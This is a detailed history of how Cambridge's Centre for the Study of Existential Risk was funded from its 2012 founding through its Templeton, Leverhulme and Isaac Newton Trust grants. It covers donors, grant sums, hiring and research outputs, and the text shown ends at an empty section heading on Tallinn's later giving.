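# How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has been funded, 2012 to 2026

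## Founding and first donations, 2012 to 2014

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Its staff study existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation would not recover, and look for ways to reduce them. CSER says its research covers biological and environmental risks, artificial intelligence (AI) and the management of extreme technological risk in general. The centre is part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which Cambridge launched in 2023. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded CSER in 2012. It had no core budget at first, and its first postdoctoral researchers started work nearly three years later.

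### The founders and the announcement

Price met Tallinn in the summer of 2011, when they shared a taxi in Copenhagen. Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price was about to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, where he already knew Rees. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the New York Times, Price (2013) wrote that he had seen a role for himself as "a kind of catalyst between these two activists", and so Tallinn came to dinner at Trinity College, where Rees had been master.

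Rees brought scientific standing as Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society. In a 2003 book, he had put the chance of civilisation ending this century as high as 50:50. Price had a Cambridge chair and took the lead in setting up the centre. Tallinn had money from the sale of Skype and had already decided how to use it. *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a winter 2018 profile in Popular Science, traces his giving to 2007, when he came across the essays of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and spent most of a year reading them.

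The three publicly launched the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk in June 2012 with eight advisers and promised to write a prospectus for a centre. In November the University of Cambridge announced that they had come together "to propose a new centre", and newspapers around the world reported it. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (betterthanwell, 2012), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, collected sixteen of the reports.

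Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who would soon run the centre from day to day, was then a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a comment on the same forum page, he explained that the founders had planned the publicity, and that CSER had published nothing because in practice it did not yet exist: "they've been founded but nobody's employed". The founders were still raising seed money to set up the centre and look for larger funds, and they had no premises or long-term income. Two months later, Price was still signing as a co-founder of "the project to establish" the centre.

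### How a centre without a core budget pays its way

A university can lend its name to a new centre and give it a host department without paying for any of the centre's research. Established professors keep their existing salaries and give the centre some of their time. Everyone else, from administrators to postdocs (researchers on fixed-term contracts after a doctorate), depends on the money the centre raises and may have to leave when it runs out. The centre applies to research councils and foundations for grants, and it also receives gifts. Restricted funds can go only to a stated project or post, while the centre can spend unrestricted funds as it judges best, for example on a researcher who is between grants.

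FHI was a few years older and much better funded, but it had little unrestricted money. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) records that it had a budget of about £700,000 a year and twelve staff. More than four-fifths of its funding came through two large projects, due to end in 2015 and 2016. Reserves and general-purpose money came to about £100,000, and FHI had recently drawn down its reserves to keep two researchers between grants. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that some of its strongest researchers could spend far more time on the questions they believed mattered most if unrestricted money funded them. Beckstead worked at FHI and warned that this might have led him to ask easy questions, though that is less of a concern for figures like these.

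FHI's cost per researcher is useful for judging all the funding CSER received in these years. A researcher cost FHI about £55,000 a year in salary, pension, insurance and office rent, or about £77,000 including travel, events and a share of the support staff.

### Tallinn's seed donation

In August 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then acting manager of CSER as well as academic manager of FHI, posted *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, which covered the nine months since the launch. He reported that Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) would host CSER and give it logistical support, and that the university's Centre for Science and Policy would help with contacts in government. A seed donation from Tallinn was paying for a lecture series, workshops, public outreach, and staff time on grant-writing and fundraising.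 It also paid FHI for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, and FHI could use the money to hire part-time help in his place.

Neither the post nor the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, a page for prospective donors, gives the amount. The page mentions only a "generous donation". According to Beckstead's notes, the donation was £60,000, part of which was still unspent in April 2014. By the same account, the money covered part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, travel on CSER business, a little administrative support in Cambridge, the website and the organising of workshops. Rees was preparing two of these workshops, for senior scientists and policymakers, on existential risks from emerging technologies.

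Popular Science put Tallinn's initial outlay at "close to $200,000", about twice what £60,000 was then worth (roughly $100,000), but gave no source or breakdown. Tallinn kept giving to CSER in later years, so the magazine's figure may include more than the first gift. £60,000 is the better figure for the seed donation because it came from the person managing the centre, who stated it within about a year of first reporting the gift and listed what the money bought.

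At FHI's prices, £60,000 would have kept one researcher for a little over a year at bare cost, or for about nine months with the usual support. A LessWrong reader complained, roughly, that the founders were not paying for more themselves. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that Price and Rees were not wealthy enough to do so and that Tallinn was already supporting FHI and other organisations. He added that a centre with outside funding, especially from respected academic funders, "probably looks more reputable" than one funded mainly by its own organisers. By that reasoning, a small donation was enough if it brought in a large grant from someone else.

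### The European bid

The founders' first large application went to the European Research Council (ERC), which funds academic research across the European Union. After the November launch, Price approached FHI about joint bids, and in January 2013 they submitted "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta were to lead the project. The grant would have paid for a five-year programme, CSER's first, and for joint work between the Cambridge and Oxford groups. Tallinn's money cannot have helped much with writing the bid, because only weeks earlier Ó hÉigeartaigh had described the founders as still looking for seed funds.

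The bid to the European Research Council (ERC) passed the first two rounds, and in August 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to be hiring a full research team the following spring. The ERC rejected the bid in the last round, though CSER told its supporters that the assessors had ranked it highly. Ó hÉigeartaigh called it a long shot in any case, because "we were asking for a lot of money" for something that was not a traditional academic discipline. He did not state the amount there, but according to Beckstead's notes, "a large grant they recently applied for", almost certainly this one, was for around £5 million, enough for a full-time director, eight or nine postdocs, a project manager and an administrator. An application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council that autumn was also ranked highly but failed.

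Some years later Ó hÉigeartaigh told the journalist Richard Sergay that traditional funding bodies do not easily support such far-reaching, interdisciplinary projects. Sergay was interviewing him for the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF), by then one of CSER's main funders, which gave him a reason to contrast it with traditional funders. The two rejections fit his explanation, but the ERC had no rule against the subject. In August 2015 it gave Bostrom €2 million for research on decisions about speculative but potentially catastrophic threats, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). Bostrom's request was smaller and came from a single established professor whose institute was already running. The Cambridge bid's size and novelty may have hurt it as much as its topic did.

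### Two more donors, and the position in April 2014

CSER announced two new donors in the same notice as the ERC's decision. Matt Wage worked in finance, belonged to the effective altruist organisation 80,000 Hours and had helped to establish The Life You Can Save, a charity that encourages giving to the world's poorest people. Victoria Elenowitz was managing director of Golden Seeds, a New York fund that invests in young companies, and had supported Cambridge before. Over the coming year, their gifts were to add to Tallinn's and pay for workshops and lectures, grant-writing and fundraising, building a research network, and work with the media. CSER did not publish the size of either gift.

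Beckstead's notes list two further amounts without naming the donors. One was £24,000, which let Ó hÉigeartaigh move to Cambridge and work for CSER four days a week. The other was a commitment of £50,000 a year, expected to last three years. Wage and Elenowitz may well have given some of this money, but no published source connects them with either amount.

The £50,000 is the first money in the record meant for research, but CSER needed another £20,000 a year to hire one postdoc. Ó hÉigeartaigh was not excited by that prospect because he thought a single researcher would be a poor test of the project. He wanted a full-time coordinator and at least two postdocs. With £1.5 million to £2 million, the centre could have a director, four postdocs and a half-time administrator for three years. An application for £1.5 million to "a major foundation" was due to go in at the end of May.

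One interested foundation typically paid only half the cost of a project. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the quickest route to a full launch might be for CSER to cover the other half of the first year from seed money and donations. Small unrestricted gifts could therefore bring in an equal amount of restricted funding, which is a good reason to spend early donations slowly.

### What the early money shaped

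Hardly any of the early money went into research. In April 2014, CSER's first priority was to raise enough to begin a research programme. Its second, which was going well, was to widen its network and add influential people to its advisory boards. The number of advisers had grown from eight in June 2012 to 26 by the spring of 2014, including Stephen Hawking, according to Whitehead's *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind* in the South China Morning Post. The founders had also given their first public lecture in February, in one of the university's large halls. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that founders and advisers were already having "a substantial impact" through such events and advice to policymakers, but he was looking for funds at the time and gave no measure of that impact.

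*Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's case study for Britain's 2021 assessment of university research, dates the start of the work behind CSER's influence to 2012 and includes a 2014 article in *Science* that Dasgupta co-wrote. However, Dasgupta had been an emeritus professor since 2010, and the case study does not link the article to CSER's donations. Apart from professors who already had posts at Cambridge, the earliest start date on the case study's staff list is April 2015. The postdocs started that September, after CSER had won its first large grants, including one from TWCF.

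There is some evidence that Tallinn's interest in AI set the centre's agenda, which a donor can do without paying for a single paper. Price wrote that AI was the case "that got me into this business", and Tallinn had made that case to him. The university's November 2012 announcement begins with the mathematician Jack Good's 1965 prediction of an ultra-intelligent machine and is mostly about that idea. Tallinn later told Popular Science that the centre's other subjects were "really just gateway drugs", topics that might draw people in until they took runaway AI seriously.

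The founders' own lists of risks were wider from the start. In their statement of June 2012, reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012), they named AI first, then biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, and the possible extreme effects of climate change. Ó hÉigeartaigh noted during the launch that Rees put biological risks at the top. Price defended the broad focus on technology by arguing that natural dangers such as asteroids were better studied and probably smaller. Price also admitted that he had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi. Climate change stayed on the list even though Tallinn wrote in *Existential Risk*, a short piece for the website Edge, that he could make no significant difference to global warming.

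Tallinn's concern about AI explains much about why the centre exists and how it was publicised. That influence came through conversation with Price, before there was a centre to fund. It does not seem to have narrowed the programme, and none of the stated uses of the £60,000 was specific to a field of research. Tallinn could also fund work on AI more directly, and by 2018 he had given more than $600,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, and more than $310,000 to FHI.

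## The first Templeton grant and the first research team, 2015 to 2018

### The open call of March 2015

CSER advertised for its first researchers before it had announced a large grant. On 22 March 2015, *New research vacancies at CSER* invited applications for up to four postdoctoral posts on "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk". Extreme technological risk was CSER's term for catastrophic threats from new technology. *Postdoctoral researcher*, CSER's advert on a jobs site for philosophers, described a two-year project to be led by Price and managed by Ó hÉigeartaigh.

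Three subprojects were ready to start. Dasgupta would work with a postdoc on the ethics and evaluation of extreme risks. The conservation biologist William Sutherland would work with one on horizon-scanning, in which a group of experts tries to spot important developments early, and Robert Doubleday of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy would work with one on responsible innovation. Applicants could instead propose their own project in up to 1,500 words. CSER would mainly judge how well the person and the proposal suited its broad aims. The version of the call in 80,000 Hours' *Get paid to do existential risk reduction research* (2015) listed aims ranging from AI and synthetic biology to geoengineering and catastrophic loss of biodiversity.

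A reader on LessWrong could not work out which fields CSER had in mind. Price replied that the centre did not want to list them, because applicants would have "ideas we haven't thought of yet". In *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)*, Ó hÉigeartaigh linked this openness to CSER's funding, which included some "more unconstrained" money for postdocs as well as grants for several well-defined subprojects. He expected later calls to be much narrower, because the centre would have to find particular people for particular grants.

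No published source names the project's funders. Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, reported that Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised enough from grants and individual donors to fund three postdocs. In his undated *Curriculum Vitae*, from about 2015, Ó hÉigeartaigh put the project at £0.8 million from "combined funding sources". Tallinn, Wage or Elenowitz may have been among the donors, but no record confirms this. The sum is plausible, since four postdocs would have cost about £620,000 over two years at FHI's full cost of £77,000 a year for each researcher.

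CSER appointed three researchers. Bonnie Wintle, who came from a centre for biosecurity risk analysis, took on the horizon-scanning with Sutherland. The other two worked on subjects that were not on the list. Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science who had been working at Google, began a classification of catastrophic scenarios. Yang Liu, a decision theorist from Columbia University, worked on decision theory for advanced AI, an interest he shared with Price.

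### The grant and the foundation behind it

The first large grant began on 1 October 2015. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, the public record of the award, lists $2,744,668 (about £1.8 million) over three years, or about $915,000 a year, with Price as director. The size and date would fit the £1.5 million application that CSER had planned to send to "a major foundation" in May 2014, though no source connects the two.

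The investor Sir John Templeton founded the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) in 1996. It is one of three charities he set up, alongside the John Templeton Foundation and the Templeton Religion Trust, according to TWCF's *Sir John Templeton*. TWCF's *Transforming lives across the world* describes the foundation's subject as "what it means to be human" and includes spiritual progress among its core values.

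CSER's project had a more practical aim. The team would start with a rough model of what managing extreme technological risk requires, put parts of it into practice, and revise it based on what worked. TWCF expected scientific papers, best practices for reducing risk, and a larger community of scholars, technologists and policymakers who understood the problem.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV lists four grants that he then held with others:

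| Grant | Sum | Funder |
|---|---|---|
| Managing Extreme Technological Risk | £1.8 million | TWCF |
| Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk | £0.8 million | Several, none named |
| Extreme Technological Risk and the Global Environment | £0.3 million | Not named |
| Strategic research centre for AI policy, joint with Oxford | £1 million | Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that Tallinn co-founded |

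Excluding the joint centre with Oxford, TWCF was providing about three-fifths of CSER's money, so one foundation's decision could determine whether CSER succeeded or failed.

### Four posts with set subjects

CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (October 2015) advertised the posts the new grant would pay for. This time the centre had chosen the subjects of all three research posts.

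The first was the evaluation of extreme technological risk. Policymakers often compare the costs and benefits of a technology by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability. That method has problems when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous, or when most of the people affected have not been born. The postdoc would study these problems under Dasgupta's guidance, and CSER had funds for the post until 30 September 2018, according to CSER's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*.

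Another postdoc would study the culture of science and report to Price. The hypothesis was that scientists' usual habits are poorly suited to managing extreme risks over the long term, and that some "tweaking" might help. The full advert, also headed *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, listed topics including inductive risk (the danger of acting on a conclusion that turns out to be wrong) and the case for unconventional "breakout thinking". The last research post was on responsible innovation, meaning how to make the developers of powerful technologies more aware of risk without discouraging innovation. CSER also wanted an academic project manager to coordinate the research, deal with policymakers and industry, and help develop the centre.

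The contrast with March is good evidence that a large grant narrows what a centre can hire for, as Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted. An applicant with a new idea about nanotechnology, for example, could have made a case for it in the spring but had no obvious post to apply for in the autumn.

The evidence that TWCF chose the subjects is weaker. Two of the three, evaluation and responsible innovation, had already appeared in the March call, and Dasgupta was attached to evaluation both times. CSER seems to have found a foundation willing to pay for projects it already wanted to do. But Hebden reported in April that major grants were already in the works, so CSER might have drafted the March subprojects with an application to TWCF in mind.

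Catherine Rhodes arrived in January 2016 and combined project management with research on biological risks. The philosopher Simon Beard joined in April to work on evaluation, and Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science, joined in June to work on scientific culture. No source states who filled the responsible innovation post. The most likely candidate is Julius Weitzdörfer, who joined in the same period to study law and governance.

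At FHI's full cost per post, four posts would have used about £310,000 a year, roughly half of the grant. Neither CSER nor TWCF published a budget for the rest. Some of it probably paid for Price's time, since the Berggruen Institute's *Huw Price* lists TWCF as supporting his work under this project. Some went towards a three-day conference in 2016 on AI, environmental damage and bioengineering, for which CSER also thanked FLI and the Hauser-Raspe Foundation.

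### What the team produced

The foundation's money also supported people CSER had hired through the open call. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), by Avin, Wintle and four colleagues, lists TWCF as its sponsor. The paper sorts disaster scenarios by the critical systems they would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and the failures of prevention or response that would let it happen. Sorting scenarios this way can show where very different threats share a weak point, so that one policy might reduce several of them. The paper grew out of the subject Avin had chosen, which suggests that the terms of the grant gave the centre some freedom to decide what to research.

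Wintle also led a horizon scan, *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017), which had 29 authors, including Rhodes, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Doubleday and Sutherland. It is the clearest example of the grant achieving its aims, because it drew biologists and policy specialists from outside CSER into its subject.

Other outputs had less to do with catastrophe. Of the eight that TWCF lists on its page for the grant, two are about whether a person can meaningfully assign a probability to taking an action while still deciding whether to take it. The question matters to decision theorists and perhaps to designers of AI systems that reason about their own choices. Another, by Currie and the philosopher Kim Sterelny, is a defence of storytelling in the historical sciences. The grant's set subjects evidently constrained whom CSER hired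 more than what those researchers wrote.

*Managing Extreme Technological Risk* (Rhodes, 2024), which shares the project's name, came out more than five years after the grant ended. It collects chapters on scientific culture, foresight, evaluation and responsible innovation, which closely match the subjects CSER advertised in 2015. Some contributors, such as Luke Kemp, were not on the first team.

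A paper on how Parliament could represent future generations had an effect outside the university. The doctoral student Natalie Jones and two co-authors published it in a special issue of the journal *Futures* that Currie edited and that grew out of the 2016 conference. CSER counts the paper among the resources of the TWCF project. Jones and her co-authors recommended an all-party parliamentary group, an informal group of members from both Houses, and CSER researchers then helped to create one. In a 2021 University of Cambridge case study, the group's coordinator said that without this research the group "would not exist". The coordinator was not a neutral source, since CSER had hosted the group's secretariat in its first year, but the recommendation did come before the group. TWCF contributed indirectly by paying for the conference and supporting the research programme, while Jones was a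 student and CSER affiliate.

### Why so much philosophy

In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that "our initial successful grants had a heavy philosophy and social science component". He put this down partly to the centre's "initial reputational resources, leadership, and opportunities", and expected later grants to pay for more scientists and technology specialists. On this account, CSER was good at winning money for philosophy and social science because it had a famous philosopher in charge and a humanities centre as its host. Alternatively, TWCF, a foundation interested in human nature and spiritual progress, may simply have preferred philosophy.

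The open call is a useful test because some of its funding was not tied to a subject. Two of the three people CSER chose were philosophers, which TWCF's preferences cannot easily explain unless it was also one of the unnamed funders. Price had also been thinking about scientific culture since about 2012, well before TWCF paid anyone to study it. His essay *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), which became a chapter of Rhodes's book, is about what cold fusion, a claimed form of nuclear fusion near room temperature that most physicists dismiss, can teach about risk and scientific reputation. In the acknowledgements, he thanked TWCF for supporting part of the work and other people for discussing the material with him over the previous ten years.

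The rival explanation also has some support. In 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped a candidate apply for funding to model the extreme risks of geoengineering with sulphate aerosols, in partnership with a climate specialist's group in Germany, but the funder rejected the application. If funders rejected CSER's more technical proposals and accepted its philosophical ones, their choices shaped the team even if they never asked for a change. The word "opportunities" in Ó hÉigeartaigh's account is broad enough to include this.

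On balance, the founders' interests explain the subjects better than TWCF's preferences do. The published record contains no request from TWCF for more philosophy, and TWCF filed the grant under the funding area "Other Charitable Purposes" rather than "Big Questions". But CSER has not published its application or a list of its rejected applications, and either could change this judgement.

### The objection to Templeton money

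Some scientists object to Templeton money of any kind because they think its purpose is to make religion respectable by tying it to science. They had raised this objection in April 2011, when Martin Rees, one of CSER's founders, won the £1 million Templeton Prize for "exceptional contributions to affirming life's spiritual dimension". *For the love of God... scientists in uproar at £1m religion prize* (Connor, 2011) collected the reactions. Richard Dawkins said the award would look great on Templeton's CV but "not so good on Martin's". The biologist Jerry Coyne called the foundation "sneakier than the creationists", and the philosopher Anthony Grayling compared its project to mixing astrology with astronomy. The chemist Harry Kroto said there was a feeling among researchers that the prize went to the most senior scientist willing to say something nice about religion.

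Rees replied that he saw no reason for concern, because the foundation supported worthwhile research at Cambridge and many other places. He had no religious beliefs and took the award as a sign that the people who gave it were "not too narrow in their sympathies".

The argument Connor reported was about the prize. CSER did not yet exist, and the TWCF grant was four years away.

Grayling's complaint would be a weak objection to the grant, because neither the stated aims nor the job adverts contain any theology. The Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) did pay for theology in Cambridge in the same years, through a separate and much larger award. TWCF's *The Science of Human Flourishing* records $5,813,304 for the Faraday Institute to bring together leaders in science, technology and theology. Dasgupta also worked with the Vatican on climate change, but the workshop in May 2014 and the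 report in April 2015 both came before CSER's grant began.

Dawkins's point is harder to dismiss, because a foundation can gain standing from respected scientists whatever its money pays for, even if it does not interfere with their work. Templeton World Charity Foundation did use CSER in its publicity, and its *Managing Extreme Technological Risk with the University of Cambridge (video)* (2021) features Rees, Price, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes. Most funders advertise the work they support, though, and whether this is a real drawback depends on one's view of Templeton's wider aims.

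### The Leverhulme grant and the move of AI work

In December 2015, two months after the TWCF grant began, a British research funder called the Leverhulme Trust gave Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which would study AI. This grant was much larger than TWCF's, and it moved some of CSER's future work to CFI. The centre was one of four new ones the trust chose in a competition, according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*. Price became director, and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani became deputy director. CFI had partner groups at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

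CSER staff had developed the proposal with CRASSH, their host, but CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) made clear that the new centre would be separate. The money did not go into CSER's budget. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015) that CFI would have a broader remit than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence. Its staff would also study nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons.

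By the summer of 2016 CSER was calling CFI a spin-off, and most of the new AI posts were planned for CFI. It intended to hire five postdocs in Cambridge to work on technical AI safety, forecasts of AI progress, AI policy and philosophy. Liu was the only postdoc at CSER whose listed field was AI, and the centre was considering one more. Ó hÉigeartaigh also expected to raise money through CFI for further AI safety projects.

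AI, the subject that had brought Tallinn and Price together, thus had a decade of secure funding at CFI, while CSER had three years. CSER kept working on AI. Avin helped to write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on security threats that came out of a workshop CSER had organised with FHI. But Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh could now place new AI researchers at CFI, which left CSER freer to hire for biological and environmental risks. The two had sought the CFI grant themselves, and the University of Cambridge's *A Fair Go* traces CFI to Price's interest in AI. The trust's money made this division of work possible, but there is no sign that the trust had asked for it.

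### A larger team with an end date

CSER grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016. Tatsuya Amano, who studied environmental risks, was due to join in September, and the centre was about to interview for an administrator and another postdoc in biological risk.

CSER's support staff had not kept up with its growth. Most of its grants did not allow it to hire people for project management, communications, fundraising or administration, and Ó hÉigeartaigh described the centre as heavily constrained in these areas. The TWCF grant was a partial exception, since it covered Rhodes's post. Ó hÉigeartaigh also wanted unrestricted money, for example to hold a workshop at short notice or fund a promising doctoral student.

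More seriously, the grants would all run out at about the same time. CSER had enough money for most of its planned work until the middle of 2018, but in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that, without new money, its overall funding would end that September. The existing grants were fully committed. He therefore made raising funds for after 2018 the main goal of the next two years, ahead of further growth.

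Currie left on 31 August 2018, a month before the TWCF grant ended. Avin, Beard and Rhodes stayed, and TWCF later gave CSER a second grant.

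## Renewal through foundations, donors and Cambridge funds, 2019 to 2022

CSER's first grants were due to run out in September 2018, and its second Templeton grant did not start until December 2019. The centre covered the gap with Cambridge funds, private gifts and jointly funded posts. In March 2018 the Isaac Newton Trust, a Cambridge charity, granted CSER £668,145 over five years, the first large award for the new period.

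### The Isaac Newton Trust

Trinity College set up the Isaac Newton Trust in 1988 to support education and research across the university. *Our Charitable Status* describes the Trust as a connected institution of the University of Cambridge, with senior Cambridge academics as its trustees, but it is a separate legal body with its own money. Trinity was providing £1.5 million of the Trust's annual income of about £2 million, according to the Trust's *Annual Report* for 2018–19. The previous year's *Annual Report* calls the Trust "neither wholly of the College, nor of the University". A Cambridge college had therefore donated the money for the grant and a committee of professors had awarded it, but the university had not taken CSER onto its own budget.

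CSER applied to the Trust at a good time. In 2015 the trustees had decided they held more unspent income than a charity could justify, and they began to offer "strategic" grants of up to £1 million over five years. Applications had to come through the head of one of the university's Schools, which are groups of faculties, so a centre needed some standing in Cambridge to apply. The November 2017 call drew nine bids. Seven reached the second round, and the Trust funded all seven at least in part. CSER's award was about a third of the £1.9 million the Trust committed to strategic grants that year. By the summer of 2019 the Trust had spent its reserves down to the amount it had already promised and was rethinking its grant-giving, so a bid two years later would have been much less likely to succeed.

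The founders also had a connection to the Trust through Rees. The master of Trinity was automatically a trustee until July 2017, so Rees must have sat on the board while he was master. None of CSER's founders was a trustee when the Trust made the award, and nothing published suggests that they influenced the decision.

The Isaac Newton Trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018) lists the money under Price's name as a contribution to salaries, and the Trust's *Strategic Awards prior to 2019-20* lists it as "post-doc Fellows". In a report written in February 2020, CSER (2020) described posts for up to three research associates and one senior research associate, on a grant running to August 2024. These were probably the same posts. CSER did not name the grant, but the end date fits a five-year award that began in September 2019.

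The cost fits too, if outside donors matched the Trust's money. The award came to about £134,000 a year, which at FHI's 2014 prices would have covered the bare cost of two researchers and part of a third. An equal sum from donors would have raised the total to nearly five researchers. The Trust required matching money for most of the awards it made at that meeting, usually from outside the university. *Fundraising Success*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes, confirms that "generous philanthropists and foundations" supplied matching funds but gives no amounts.

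The new posts were open to people from any relevant field, who could join existing work or start something new. CSER had last advertised so broadly in March 2015, when it also had some flexible funding.

### From start-up to established centre

In the same announcement, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes wrote that the funding marked CSER's shift from a "start-up" research group to "an established part of the landscape", in Cambridge and in global debates. They were writing to supporters and had reason to sound confident, but the centre's position had changed. A Cambridge body had judged it worth funding from money that any part of the university could have claimed. The new grants also ended at different times, the Templeton money in November 2022 and the posts in August 2024, whereas in 2018 nearly all the funding had been due to end at once.

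Rhodes became the centre's executive director and took charge of a collaboration with the Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College. Ó hÉigeartaigh became co-director and led AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme that CSER ran jointly with CFI.

CSER's funding was less secure than the word "established" implied, though. The Trust's policy was to help start new projects and to commit to none for more than five years. CSER's researchers were still on fixed-term contracts, and the centre would have to replace the Trust's contribution in 2024.

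It is also unclear how CSER paid everyone between the two Templeton grants, though it did so partly by sharing costs. That spring, CSER (2019) reported that Ellen Quigley had joined to study how large investors could address climate change and biodiversity loss, with a centre at Cambridge's Judge Business School paying part of the cost. Jess Whittlestone, who worked on foresight and AI policy, was already a postdoc at CFI. Quigley's report on business school rankings came out during this period, and four days later the Financial Times announced a complete review of its ranking method. CSER claimed some credit for this, but two dozen business leaders had also pressed for change in a letter to the newspaper.

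### The second Templeton grant

The Templeton World Charity Foundation lists a grant of $1,606,435 for *A Science of Global Risk*, running from 1 December 2019 to 30 November 2022, with Rees as director. This was about 41% less than its first grant, which also covered three years. The annual average fell from $915,000 to $535,000 (roughly £410,000). Even with the Isaac Newton Trust's contribution, CSER received less per year than it had from Templeton alone under the first grant. Neither Templeton nor CSER has explained the cut.

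The two projects differed in subject as well as funding. The first was about new technologies, which the Templeton World Charity Foundation said might put the power to do catastrophic harm "in dangerously few human hands". The second was about any risk whose impact could not be contained within one region or industry, such as pandemics, the loss of biodiversity and the malicious use of AI. The argument for funding it was that many researchers study climate change or nuclear war separately, but few study how such risks interact.

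The work had three strands. In the first, researchers would build tools to forecast global risks and model the connections between them. In the second, they would write practical policy proposals with the people who might use them. In the third, they would find those users in governments, companies, civil society and universities, and build a community around the research. CSER promised academic papers, policy reports, two books and work for the media.

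Three people joined on the new grant in early 2020:

- Lara Mani, a geoscientist, would test which ways of communicating global risk lead people to act. For her doctorate she had developed video games to teach people in the Eastern Caribbean about volcanoes.
- Clarissa Rios Rojas, a molecular biologist who had worked at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, would design policy together with the groups it affected.
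- Catherine Richards, an engineer finishing a doctorate at Cambridge, became Rees's part-time research assistant and supported the programme.

None of the three new recruits was a philosopher, whereas philosophers had filled two of the posts on the first grant. Two of the recruits were hired to share research with people outside the university, which had mainly been the project manager's job in 2015. None of the new staff worked mainly on forecasting, the first of the three strands, so it must have depended largely on researchers the centre already had.

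The outputs CSER lists for the project closely match the recruits' backgrounds. Mani and colleagues evaluated the public warnings during the eruption of La Soufrière on St Vincent in 2020 and 2021, and she co-wrote a paper on the ethics of deliberately interfering with volcanoes. Richards and two co-authors studied hunger and mass mortality under runaway global warming. Rios Rojas led a report on connecting scientists with the people who govern catastrophic risks. CSER also lists a survey of options for slowing the spread of the coronavirus, and a horizon scan by the CSER researcher Luke Kemp and three co-authors of technologies that could matter for public health.

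Volcanoes do not appear in the foundation's description of the grant. The team studied them because the person CSER hired to study communication happened to be an expert on them. The terms of the grant explain the turn towards policy and outreach much better than the choice of disasters. CSER may well have proposed that turn itself, rather than TWCF asking for it, because one of CSER's papers had already led to a parliamentary group.

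### What the other donors paid for

In their announcement, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes thanked ten donors by name, including the Isaac Newton Trust and TWCF, but did not say how much each had given or for what. It is unclear how most of the other donors' money was used.

The Blavatnik Family Foundation, investor Len Blavatnik's charity, is the easiest funder to match to an activity, because CSER named a lecture series after it. In October 2019 Zia Mian gave the Blavatnik Public Lecture "A Conceivable Horizon of Horror", and in November Grethe Helene Evjen spoke about the Svalbard seed vault, which stores crop seeds in case of disaster. CSER has not published what the series cost.

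The Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, founded by the investor Jeremy Grantham and his wife Hannelore, funded work on environmental risk. One of CSER's four research areas was extreme risks and the global environment. The foundation is an obvious candidate for the unnamed funder of the £0.3 million environmental project on Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV, but no record confirms it.

The list again included the Hauser-Raspe Foundation, which had helped with the 2016 conference. It also included Luke Ding, an individual donor, and Ahren Innovation Capital, an investment firm. CSER has not linked any of the three to a particular post or project in this period. Their gifts may have been unrestricted or may have gone towards matching the Trust's grant.

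CSER's *Support us* describes in general terms what donations paid for: workshops and reports, visits by outside experts, travel, public events and postdoctoral researchers. The visits of four researchers in summer 2019 are an example of what small sums can do. One wrote a report with Avin on who is accountable for lethal autonomous weapons, another worked on Kemp's database of the rise and fall of civilisations, and a third co-wrote two papers with CSER staff. CSER did not say who paid for the visits.

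Some outside grants were smaller still. In its May 2021 round, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants on behalf of donors in the effective altruism movement, gave $6,917 to pay for a research assistant for Whittlestone and Avin.

### Tallinn's later money

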